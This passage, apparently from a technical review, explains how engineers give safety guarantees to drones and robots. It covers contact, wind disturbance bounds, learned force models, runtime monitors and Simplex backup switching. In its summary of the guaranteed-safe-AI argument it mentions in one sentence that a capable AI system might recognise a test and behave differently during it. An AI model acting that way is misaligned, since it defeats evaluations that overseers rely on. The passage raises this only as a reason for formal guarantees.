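### Games with landings

Differential games can include contact directly if each mode has its own value function. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, use the usual equation while the state flows and add a rule for jumps. If a state x in mode q must jump to R(x) in mode q′, then

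V(x, q) = V(R(x), q′).

A falling robot is therefore as safe just before landing as it is just after. When several jumps are possible, the calculation uses the one with the best value if the controller chooses and the one with the worst value if the environment chooses.

In a simulation with four state variables, a jumping robot could push against the ground but couldn't steer in the air. Its original controller ignored obstacles. A safety filter based on the value function made the robot jump early and fast enough to clear them. To do this, the filter had to account for the whole flight before take-off.

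Modes add to the computation a grid usually requires, because the total grows with the square of the number of modes. For a hand with 59,049 modes, that square is about 3.5 billion. The algorithm also avoids Zeno behaviour only by using a finite time step, so the values it computes are approximate.

Borquez and colleagues tested a four-legged robot on an obstacle course using only four modes, which represented ways of walking rather than individual footfalls. The planner used the robot's position, heading and speed. Calculating the grid took seven hours. A separate controller moved the legs. Borquez and colleagues assumed that everything the planner left out, including errors by the leg controller, changed the robot's velocity by at most 0.5 metres per second.

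This arrangement is a contract between the planner and the leg controller, and engineers had only estimated its limit from experience. In simulation with added disturbances of 0.4 metres per second, the robot reached the goal in 99 of 100 runs, but only 81% of those runs were free of collisions, compared with 48% for the best competing planner. Borquez and colleagues explain that the added disturbance and the leg controller's errors could together exceed the limit of 0.5 metres per second. The collisions averaged about 5 centimetres deep, which was within the grid's error. The real robot had no collisions in ten trials with each of two leg controllers, one of them learned, even though people pushed and pulled it.

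### Limits on force and energy

Zhang and colleagues describe how engineers protect robots and their surroundings without a proof for every contact mode. Engineers often start with a force envelope, which limits the size of a force, how quickly it changes and the total impulse. The limits can be stricter near a fragile surface.

Compliance makes these limits easier to meet. Under impedance control, a robot behaves as if a spring and damper connected it to its commanded position. If that position is 1 centimetre inside a rigid wall, a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre produces a force of 2 newtons, while a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre produces 200 newtons. Most of the learning methods in the survey therefore output targets for position, force or stiffness, and a conventional controller computes the motor torques.

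Software can add further protection in two ways. An energy tank limits the total energy the robot can put into its surroundings, so repeated small pushes can't add up to a large one. A safety filter can enforce a force limit, but is harder to design than a filter for free motion because force limits depend on the contact mode and often on higher derivatives of position.

*Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Brown, Hollinger and Lee, 2026) describes a network trained to choose between position control and force control for each direction of motion. When inserting a peg, for example, a robot can control the downward force while it searches sideways for the hole. In more than 1,600 insertions with a real arm, the new policy succeeded 68% of the time when position estimates were very noisy, compared with 33% for a policy that controlled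 only position. It also used up to about 30% less force than a policy that varied the arm's stiffness. These results are measured averages, so they don't guarantee a limit on the force in any single insertion.

### An honest contract for a gripper or a probe

A gripper with limited motor force could offer a worst-case guarantee against squeezing too hard if it closes slowly. A guarantee against dropping things needs much stronger assumptions. If each of two fingers presses with 10 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.4, friction can hold 8 newtons, or about 800 grams. If a wet surface halves the friction, the limit falls to about 400 grams. The gripper's contract should specify the largest mass and lowest friction it covers, and tests would have to measure how often real objects fall within those limits.

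For the inspection drone, a spring in the sensor arm can replace much of the contact analysis. Suppose a drone of mass m reaches the wall at speed v while a steady force F pushes it forward. If the spring has stiffness k and the tip is very light, conservation of energy limits the force of the first impact to

F + √(F² + kmv²).

A 3-kilogram drone that touches the wall at 0.1 metres per second and pushes with 2 newtons through a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre exerts at most 10 newtons, the limit in its original contract. The spring needs 5 millimetres of travel. With an arm a hundred times stiffer, the force could reach almost 80 newtons.

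This guarantee holds for any wall, because a softer wall only reduces the force, and for any neural network whose commands stay within the limits on speed and push. It covers only the first impact because, without an energy tank, a controller that pushed harder during compression than during rebound could add energy with every bounce.

Engineers would still have to widen the flight controller's contract to allow for the force from the wall. The spring also doesn't guarantee that the probe stays in place, which depends on friction, or that the force settles near 2 newtons, which depends on the flight controller. The limit on the push includes the wind as well as the rotors, so this contract relies on a bound for gusts near the wall.

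## What can be promised about a drone in turbulent air?

The inspection drone's contracts describe the air very crudely. In them, a wind below 5 metres per second pushes on the drone with at most 3 newtons. The Navier-Stokes equations describe air much better, giving the acceleration of each small parcel of fluid from the forces on it. But engineers rarely add these equations to a drone's model, because the air has too many variables, nobody can measure its state, and the drone keeps changing that state.

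### Why the air stays out of the model

The state of the air includes its velocity at every point. A box of air 3 metres on each side contains 27 million 1-centimetre cells, which have 81 million velocity components, three for each cell. The benchmark quadrotor has only 12 state variables. Even 1-centimetre cells would miss the smallest eddies.

*WESPR* (Habib, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) drastically simplifies the flow to produce a wind map quickly enough to plan a flight. Its program computes a steady, two-dimensional flow around obstacles in about five seconds, using a Reynolds number of 250. This number is the speed of the flow times the size of the obstacle, divided by the fluid's viscosity, and flows with high values tend to be turbulent. Air passing one of the study's metre-long foam boxes at 3 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 200,000. In tests with household fans,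 following paths planned with the map reduced a small drone's largest deviation from its path by 35.6% on average. The map is therefore useful for choosing a route, but a proof would need a bound on the difference between the map and the real flow, which the method doesn't provide.

Even a perfect simulation would need the air's current state as a starting point. Small drones seldom carry airflow sensors, but their motion contains some information about the wind, because a drone has to lean into the wind to stay in place. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Al Tasim and Sun (2026) trained a network in simulation to estimate the average horizontal wind from six seconds of motion and motor commands, with a typical error of 0.40 metres per second. The network doesn't estimate individual gusts, which limit how accurately it can estimate the average.

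The drone also changes the air around it. Close to the ground, the air under the rotors can't escape freely, and the lift increases. This is called ground effect. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, give a standard formula for it, which for a single propeller of diameter D at height z multiplies the thrust by

1/(1 − (D/8z)²).

The increase is about 7% at a height of half a diameter and 33% at a quarter of a diameter. For the 1.47-kilogram drone, that would be about 1 and 5 newtons. The formula needs a tuned correction for several propellers, and it assumes steady flow, which a landing drone rarely has.

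Downwash is the air that a drone's rotors push down. According to standard rotor momentum theory, a hovering 3-kilogram drone with four 25-centimetre rotors can produce a downward flow of almost 16 metres per second. A second drone below it could therefore meet more than three times the wind speed its contract allows, even on a calm day.

These effects create a cycle between contracts. The force from the air depends on the thrust, and the flight controller chooses the thrust partly to counter that force. One way to break the cycle is to find a limit on the force that holds for every thrust the controller may choose.

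### How large should the disturbance set be?

Safety proofs usually replace the flow with a disturbance set, like the one in the braking game. The proof then covers any force within the set's limits, however complicated the flow that produced it, so the only hard part is choosing the limits.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a tradeoff in choosing the set of disturbances a safety proof covers. A large set shrinks the range of states from which the controller can guarantee safety, sometimes to nothing, while a small set may leave out forces that actually occur, in which case the proof no longer applies.

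Suppose the gust speed in one direction follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. A limit of 6 metres per second either way looks generous, because only 0.27% of independent samples exceed it. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 samples exceeds it is

1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 93%.

At one independent sample per second, that is a 17-minute flight. The limit has to be 8.8 metres per second to reduce the chance to 1% per flight, and about 11.5 metres per second to reduce it to 1% over a thousand flights.

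Drag is roughly proportional to the square of the relative wind speed, so the force grows faster than the speed. For the 2.59-kilogram drone that Al Tasim and Sun simulated, the usual drag formula gives about 0.8 newtons at 6 metres per second, 1.8 at 8.8 and 3.1 at 11.5. To protect the drone over a thousand flights, the force limit must therefore be almost four times the original. If strong gusts are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts, even that limit is too low.

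Successive gusts aren't independent either. A gust that lasts several seconds provides fewer independent samples, but it pushes the drone in the same direction for longer, like the persistent winds that could have made the airship network fail.

The Navier-Stokes equations alone can't replace measurements as the source of a limit on air speed, because they don't guarantee one for every smooth starting flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system found a solution that blows up. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster have since proved that this can happen in finite time without an outside force. Real wind speeds are still bounded, because the equations treat air as a continuous, incompressible fluid,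 and this description fails long before any speed becomes infinite.

### Neural Lander and the Lipschitz bound

Learning can make the disturbance set smaller. If a network predicts most of the force from the air, the set only has to cover the error in its predictions.

Neural Lander applied this idea to ground effect in 2018. Its network takes 12 inputs describing the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands, and outputs the force that a simple flight model leaves out. The training data came from less than six minutes of manual flight. Shi and colleagues calculated the missing force at each moment by multiplying the drone's mass by its measured acceleration, then subtracting gravity and the expected thrust.

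They also limited how abruptly the prediction can change. Each layer of the network can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Shi and colleagues rescaled the layers during training to keep this product below a chosen value. Without the rescaling, the controller sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash.

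The prediction and the motor commands depend on each other, so the controller calculates each prediction from the previous command. Repeating this calculation converges to a single answer if a change in one command causes a smaller change in the next. This is the small-gain condition again, and the Lipschitz constant has a second use here as one of the gains.

Shi and colleagues then prove that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially towards a limit of

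ε/(λ(k − Lρ)).

Here ε is the largest error in the predicted force, and k and λ are controller gains. L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and ρ limits how much the command changes in one step relative to the tracking error. If ε is 0.3 newtons, k − Lρ is 3 newtons per metre per second and λ is 2 per second, the drone ends up within 5 centimetres of its path.

This theorem has the form of a contract. It assumes that the network's prediction error is at most ε, and it guarantees a limit on the position error. Shi and colleagues assume that ε exists but do not prove a value for it. The network's Lipschitz constant isn't enough to find one, because the real force may change more abruptly than the prediction. Suppose the real and predicted forces each change by at most 2 newtons per metre of height, and the measured error at one height is 0.1 newtons. The error 5 centimetres away is then at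 most 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.3 newtons. Engineers could cover a region with such measurements, but 12 inputs would require a huge number of them, and nobody knows the Lipschitz constant of the real force. The real force can also differ between two moments with the same 12 inputs because of what the drone did a second earlier, and ε has to include that difference.

In flight tests, a conventional controller left the drone 13 centimetres above the ground when it tried to land, and Neural Lander removed this error. When the drone flew partly over a table, where ground effect stops suddenly at the edge, Neural Lander reduced the height error from 15.3 centimetres to 2.7.

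### Neural-Fly and changing wind

Neural Lander's network doesn't change after training, so it can't adapt to new wind. An overlapping group of researchers addressed this four years later. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, write the force as

f = φ(x)a,

where x describes the drone's motion and motor commands. The network φ produces a set of basic force patterns that all winds share, and the short list of numbers a determines how to mix them. Only a changes during flight. The drone adjusts it using both its tracking error and the error in its predicted force, which is much faster than retraining a network.

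O'Connell and colleagues trained φ on 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions. They also trained a second network to identify the wind from φ's output, and trained φ to prevent this, which left the information about the wind in *a*. In winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the average tracking error was 66% lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller, and 42% and 35% lower than with two adaptive controllers that estimate the force directly. The adaptive controllers respond late because they must filter noise from their measurements.

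Neural-Fly also includes a proof of exponential stability and robustness to imperfect learning. To turn this into a numerical contract, engineers would need upper limits on the part of the real force that no mixture of the patterns can reproduce, and on how quickly the right mixture can change. A gust behind a building could exceed either limit. The flight tests are evidence that both quantities were small enough in the tested winds, but they don't establish limits for other places.

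### A learned bound in a differential game

Fisac and colleagues learn the disturbance set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate of an unknown quantity at each state and a standard deviation for that estimate. For a single disturbance, the 95% range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them, so the set can be narrow where the drone has often flown and wide elsewhere.

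The second player in a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs game chooses from this set. A learning algorithm flies the drone inside the resulting safe set, and a safety controller takes over at the boundary.

They tested the method on vertical flight, which needs only two state variables, height and vertical speed. At first, the set allowed disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. In one test with this fixed set, the learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell until the safety controller applied full thrust. After about a minute, the drone roughly followed its planned path, and it never crashed.

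In a second test, the drone learned a new set from its first ten seconds of flight. This set was too small, and the measured disturbances soon approached its limits. The software detected this and kept the drone away from the ground until a larger sample gave a better set.

The proof combines worst-case and probabilistic reasoning. The drone stays safe if the real disturbance is inside the learned set at every state on some protective boundary between the drone and danger. Even if the set has a 95% chance of containing the disturbance at each state, the chance that it does so along the whole boundary can be much lower. It would be only 36% for 20 points with independent errors. Fisac and colleagues show how to calculate a joint probability, but the numerical methods they cite could handle only about 25 points at once. In the flights, the software checked only the drone's current state, so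 the guarantee was local.

The model also treats the disturbance as a fixed, smoothly varying function of the drone's state. Ground effect in still air roughly fits this assumption, but turbulence can push the drone in different directions when it returns to the same height and speed.

A third test began with a limit of 2 m/s², and after about 45 seconds a fan on the ground started blowing at the drone from the side. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but when the check was on, it detected the mismatch and the drone stayed away from the floor. The sideways wind affected the drone's height because the controllers that kept it level and in place used more of the motors' capacity. The vertical contract depended on those controllers, but its assumptions did not account for the motor capacity they needed.

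*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) presents a faster way to update the safe set and tests it in simulation. The method starts with a disturbance limit of 0.3 m/s², then replaces it with a range of three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of the Gaussian process's predicted distribution at each state. The wider range makes underestimating the disturbance less likely, but the proof depends on the Gaussian process being a good model of the air.

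### A 38-gram drone in front of a fan

In November 2025, Pan and colleagues submitted a paper for publication on an adaptive safety filter that adds a learned force to a high-order barrier condition. They tested the filter on a 38-gram quadrotor in a stream of air from a tower fan. The stream was about 55 centimetres wide and moved at 5 metres per second.

The drone's planned path was a circle with a radius of 80 centimetres, but the filter had to keep the drone at least 1 metre from the centre. The filter therefore had to intervene constantly, and the drone crossed the stream repeatedly. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and a laptop calculated its commands 100 times per second.

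Pan and colleagues ran ten trials and analysed the parts of the circle where the wind had a significant effect. The depths in this table follow from the average minimum value of their barrier function.

| Filter | Time in forbidden area | Deepest entry (approximate) | Average distance from boundary after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no wind | 0% | none | 6.4 cm |
| Ordinary | 31.1% | 19 cm | 8.3 cm |
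| Older adaptive, force varies with position | 47.2% | 12 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Older adaptive, constant force | 45.4% | 12 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Network trained during flight | 35.3% | 33 cm | 4.3 cm |
| Network trained beforehand | 15.9% | 13 cm | 4.2 cm |

With the network trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight data, the drone spent half as much time in the forbidden area as it did with the ordinary filter. The network trained during flight used only the latest ten seconds of data and needed time to adapt. With that network, the drone spent slightly more time in the forbidden area than with the ordinary filter and went deeper, although it later settled closer to the boundary.

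None of the filters kept the drone safe in the wind. The barrier theorem assumes an exact model, and Pan and colleagues don't bound the error that remains after learning. A robust barrier condition could allow for an error with a known bound, but finding that bound raises the same problem as finding ε in Neural Lander.

### When the drone should take another route

Better predictions don't help if the motors are too weak to counter the wind. *BRACE* (Choi, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) proves that each barrier condition has a threshold for the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance is below the threshold, every safe state has a permitted action that satisfies the condition. If it is above, no permitted action does so for at least one combination of state and wind direction. The threshold depends on the drone's dynamics, its control limits and the barrier function, but not on the controller.

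In their illustration, a robot can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The barrier condition limits its speed towards an obstacle, in metres per second, to twice its distance from the obstacle in metres. If wind carries the robot towards the obstacle at 2.75 metres per second, the robot still approaches at 0.75 metres per second when moving away at full speed. It can therefore satisfy the condition only when at least 37.5 centimetres away. A planner that has information about this wind can choose a path farther from the obstacle.

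BRACE, a learned planner, does this by comparing the drone's predicted and actual motion to estimate the disturbance, then adjusting the planned velocity twice per second. A conventional controller follows the plan. Choi and colleagues tested it on a small quadrotor with virtual obstacles, using four blowers to push the drone sideways with a force equal to 20 to 60% of its weight.

With the wind estimate, the drone reached its goal without entering an obstacle in 16 of 20 flights when the wind reversed direction along the route, compared with 11 of 20 for a version without the estimate. When the wind always pushed the same way, the drone succeeded in 13 of 20 flights with the estimate and 5 of 20 without it. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

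Choi and colleagues say that BRACE has no safety guarantee before testing. They instead use 2,500 simulated flights to calculate a lower limit on its success rate with 95% confidence. In a corridor where the wind's force was between 10 and 50% of the drone's weight, this limit was 64.0%. When the force was between 20 and 40%, it was 99.8%. These statistical guarantees are for simulated flights and depend heavily on the assumed distribution of wind. They also apply to the best of five training runs, chosen using separate tests. For the narrower range of winds, the worst run's limit was 78.5%.

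In a July 2026 study, Al Tasim and Sun gave a wind estimate to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In simulated average winds of 4 to 12 metres per second, its horizontal tracking error was 48% lower than that of a conventional controller without wind information. It also kept working in winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, outside its training range, where the conventional controller failed.

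The study offers no proof, and its simulated air is simpler than real air. The turbulence is a fixed pattern on a grid with points about 19 metres apart, and the drone does not affect it. The simulation therefore leaves out ground effect and downwash, which matter most to a drone working beside a wall.

### A wind contract for the inspection drone

The inspection drone's engineers could use Neural Lander's force calculation to measure the effect of the airflow without modelling the flow itself. Applying conformal prediction to the largest unexplained force in each flight would give a bound like the one on the camera's distance error.

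The flight controller could then have a worst-case proof against any force within the bound, and the combined guarantee would again be statistical. As with the camera, the calibration flights would have to use the same controller. They would also have to include flying close to walls, which affect the air around the drone, and be spread over many days. A hundred flights on one calm afternoon share the same weather, so they provide little information about a windy morning.

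## What happens when the world departs from the assumptions?

Suppose the inspection drone's engineers assume a maximum wind speed based on many days of measurements, and one morning the wind exceeds it. The flight controller still satisfies its contract, but only because a contract requires nothing of a component once the assumption fails. The engineers' proofs remain correct, but they no longer rule out the drone hitting the wall.

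The main objection to safety contracts is that a proof concerns a model, and nobody can prove that the physical world matches it. Critics point out that formal verification has mostly succeeded with software and circuits. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it on the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain design errors, but it didn't cover the landing or transistor failures on the way. For a drone, even perfect equations for the air would require measurements of the air's current state, which nobody can make.

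Some supporters of the method share part of this concern. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supported formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but said that many papers substantially over-claim.

### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems in critical roles should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the model.

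They argue that test results carry over only if later use resembles the tests, and that people may deliberately search for inputs the testers missed. A capable AI system might even recognise a test and behave differently during it. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers also use safety margins and inspections, so the comparison supports good models more than proofs.

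Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about models in several ways. One answer is to include the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A drone that makes ten decisions per second makes 12,000 in a 20-minute flight. If ε, the probability of an error at each decision, is one in a million, the guarantee for the whole flight is 98.8%. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee falls to 30%. If errors are independent, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million takes about three million decisions without an error, or 83 hours of flying in representative conditions.

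They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument doesn't apply to the drone, which can injure someone without any plan.

Their most general answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model makes those beliefs explicit. Even testing relies on such beliefs, because its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about sampling. Making a belief explicit doesn't make it correct, but engineers then know what to check.

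### ARIA's change of course

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), set out to demonstrate such guarantees in practice. It originally planned to use AI in real cyber-physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

The plan has changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped a planned machine-learning phase, shortly before applications closed, because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that £18 million moved from that phase to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

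ARIA then shifted its applications towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical projects. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so its decision isn't evidence that physical guarantees are impossible. However, the programme ends in late 2027, and the physical demonstrations that might have resolved the critics' objections are now a later aim. Ammann's best example of past success also comes from software. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

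Ammann also lists an open problem that critics have raised, which is how an outsider can know that a proof describes the machine in question. A drone with a bent propeller or an old battery may no longer match the drone the proof describes.

### Checking assumptions in flight

The thesis describes future control systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which engineers would certify together. The monitor is the technical answer to the objection. If a contract states its assumption explicitly, software can check it during operation and act before the guarantee lapses.

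*Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, by Desai, Qadeer and Seshia, presents Drona, a programming framework built around this idea. Their example is a drone that patrols a simulated city. Its path planner and motion controllers may come from other companies or from machine learning, so the framework replaces them with simple models when it tests the rest of the software. In flight, a module around each untrusted component monitors whether the assumptions from those tests still hold and starts a recovery procedure if they might fail. ModelPlex formulas can also serve as monitors when a controller has a proved control envelope.

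Software on the inspection drone could calculate the force from the air as Neural Lander did. The flight controller's contract allows up to 3 newtons, so the monitor might trigger at 2.5. If the force can rise by at most 1 newton per second, the drone has at least half a second to act before the force exceeds the limit. The monitor adds an assumption about how quickly the force can change, which a gust at the corner of a building may violate.

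### The latest moment to switch

Engineers often organise the recovery as a Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A switch gives control to a simpler, trusted backup when the machine approaches the limit of what the backup can handle. The safety proof covers only the backup and the switch, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

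The switch must act while the backup can still recover. For example, the robot in the braking game approaches a wall at v = 10 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², but pushes of up to 1 m/s² can reduce this to b = 4 m/s², so it needs up to 12.5 metres to stop.

Braking doesn't begin immediately, though. Suppose the next sensor reading takes up to 0.1 seconds to arrive, the software takes another 0.1 to decide, and the brakes take another 0.1 to respond. If the robot keeps its speed during this delay of τ = 0.3 seconds, it needs

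vτ + v²/(2b) = 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres.

An untrusted controller might instead accelerate towards the wall throughout the delay. With the push, the acceleration a could reach 6 m/s², and the robot would need

vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) = 20.7 metres.

If the robot is 30 metres from the wall and holds its speed, it gets this close after 0.93 seconds, which is the latest the switching process can safely begin.

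| Largest push | No delay | Steady speed during delay | Acceleration during delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 12.5 m | 15.5 m | 20.7 m |
| 2 m/s² | 16.7 m | 19.7 m | 27.7 m |

The backup has its own assumptions. If it also assumes a push of at most 1 m/s², a stronger push defeats both it and the main controller. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a self-driving car's backup should guarantee less and assume less, so that it still works when the car leaves its intended conditions. A backup designed for pushes up to 2 m/s² needs more room, as the table shows. Pushes must also stay within that limit until the robot stops, which can take about four seconds after the brakes take effect.

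Noise makes the delay longer. If a monitor makes ten checks per second and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-minute flight will average 12 false alarms. Waiting for three alarms in a row would prevent nearly all of these if the errors were independent. But it would add 0.2 seconds to the delay, during which the robot would travel at least another 2 metres.

For machines with more complicated motion, software can compute a reachable set instead of a stopping distance. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes this for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and loses a thruster. The monitor observes how the vehicle's neural networks affect the vehicle, without analysing the networks themselves. It then projects the vehicle's possible motion forward, computing one reachable set for normal control and another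 for degraded control. The algorithm can stop at a deadline and return a looser set, which matters because the switch can't use a late result.

In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems with complex functions. This limits what a learned component can do to the aircraft, but doesn't establish that the component is correct. Johnson reviewed the guidance on learned components in February 2024, after discussions with manufacturers and regulators, and wrote that "no one fully knows what to do for machine learning components yet." The accepted practice was to analyse as much as possible during design and to monitor the system in operation. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, was working on the question.

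### Filtering actions and updating the safe set

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a last-resort safety filter that leaves the main controller alone until the value function reaches zero, then hands full control to a fallback policy. If there is a delay, switching at zero is too late. When the robot is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 20.7 metres from the wall, its value is still 8.2 metres, but the filter already has to switch.

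Last-resort filters can also intervene abruptly. Oh and colleagues instead use a filter that enforces a barrier condition, so it intervenes earlier and more smoothly. In a racing simulator study with 83 people, this filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no filter. It also gave drivers a greater sense of control than a last-resort filter and was at least as robust. The filter relies on a learned value function, so these results don't provide a worst-case guarantee.

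Smooth intervention matters for drones even without a human pilot, because sudden braking tilts the camera and can worsen its distance estimates. The drawback of a barrier condition is that it generally protects a smaller set of states than the last-resort rule.

Both kinds of filter depend on a safe set computed for an assumed disturbance. If the wind changes during a flight, a set computed before take-off may be out of date. The solver published in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) can recompute the set while the robot is running. It uses a graphics processor to solve differential games on grids with two, three or four state variables.

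| Problem | Grid points per variable | Updates per second, workstation | Updates per second, embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in constant wind, two variables | 200 | 147 | 54 |
| Pursuit game, three variables | 51 | 112 | 35 |
| Pursuit game, four variables | 31 | 61 | 19 |

A decade earlier, Chen and colleagues needed 12.7 hours for an aircraft game with four variables. Their grid had 108 times as many points and the game was different, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the speedup is still large. The number of variables is still limited, and with 51 points per variable, the four-variable game drops to 4.5 updates per second even on the workstation. A grid with 31 points per variable is also coarse for close work, because points 10 centimetres apart would cover only 3 metres.

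Weekly and Bayen compared their results with those of an established solver. In the three-variable game, the unsafe sets differed in size by four cells out of about 11,200. In the four-variable game, their unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller under the default settings. They traced this gap to two numerical choices, and it shrank to at most 0.6% when those choices were the same in both programs. A filter would need a margin for such differences, since they can change whether it treats a state as safe.

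The solver also ran in a simulation of six quadcopters fighting wildfires in changing wind. It calculated ten times per second which drone could reach each place first, and the fleet put out all three fires. The simulation tested whether the solver could help assign drones to fires, not whether it could prevent crashes. Weekly and Bayen did not test the solver in flight, and they leave testing it as a closed-loop safety filter to future work.

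Updating the safe set faster can't protect a robot that is already too close to the wall to stop under stronger pushes. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 metres per second, the braking robot is safe against pushes of up to 1 m/s². If the limit rises to 2 m/s², the robot needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it is outside the new safe set even if the update is instantaneous. To avoid this, the robot needs to forecast stronger pushes or keep a margin for them.

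### What monitoring can't do

Some assumptions can't be checked directly. The inspection drone can't compare its camera's estimate with the true distance to the wall, because it has no way to obtain the true distance. A laser rangefinder could provide a second estimate. If the camera and the laser each failed on one flight in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one flight in a million. But fog could affect both at once, so their failures might not be independent. It is also impossible to determine from a single flight whether that flight is exchangeable with the calibration flights, and the drone can't measure the wall's friction before the probe touches it.

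Other failures happen too quickly for a monitor to catch. Suppose the 3-kilogram drone touches the wall at 0.1 metres per second while pushing with 2 newtons. With the sensor arm's spring of 2,000 newtons per metre, the force peaks after about 71 milliseconds, but with an arm a hundred times stiffer, it peaks after about 6. A monitor that reads the force every 10 milliseconds could miss the whole rise with the stiffer arm. The spring therefore reduces the force and also gives the software time to react.

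A robot or drone may have no safe backup to switch to in the middle of a contact task. Hovering is a common fallback for a drone, but a hovering controller designed for free flight may not work while magnets hold the drone's probe to a wall. A robot hand holding a glass has a similar problem, since opening the fingers drops the glass and tightening them may break it. Before the machine makes contact, engineers would have to prove that it has a safe way to end the task, and they would have to keep that option available throughout.

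One failed assumption can also undermine several contracts. If the wind exceeds 5 metres per second, the force on the inspection drone may exceed 3 newtons. The drone may then stray more than 10 centimetres from its path, so the planner can no longer guarantee a gentle approach, and the probe may hit the wall too hard. A monitor that checks only the contact force would detect the problem only after the other assumptions had failed. When contracts form a loop, the theorem by Saoud and colleagues applies only if every part keeps its contract, so if one part breaks its contract, the proof no longer covers the others.

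Separate backups can make matters worse by issuing conflicting commands. If the camera's estimates become unreliable, its monitor might command the drone to hover while the wind monitor commands it to back away from the wall. Both commands use the same motors, so the drone needs one recovery plan for the whole machine, such as backing away using the rangefinder and then landing. That plan needs its own contract, which can't rely on the camera or the original wind limit. The drone should approach the wall only where it has room to carry out the plan.
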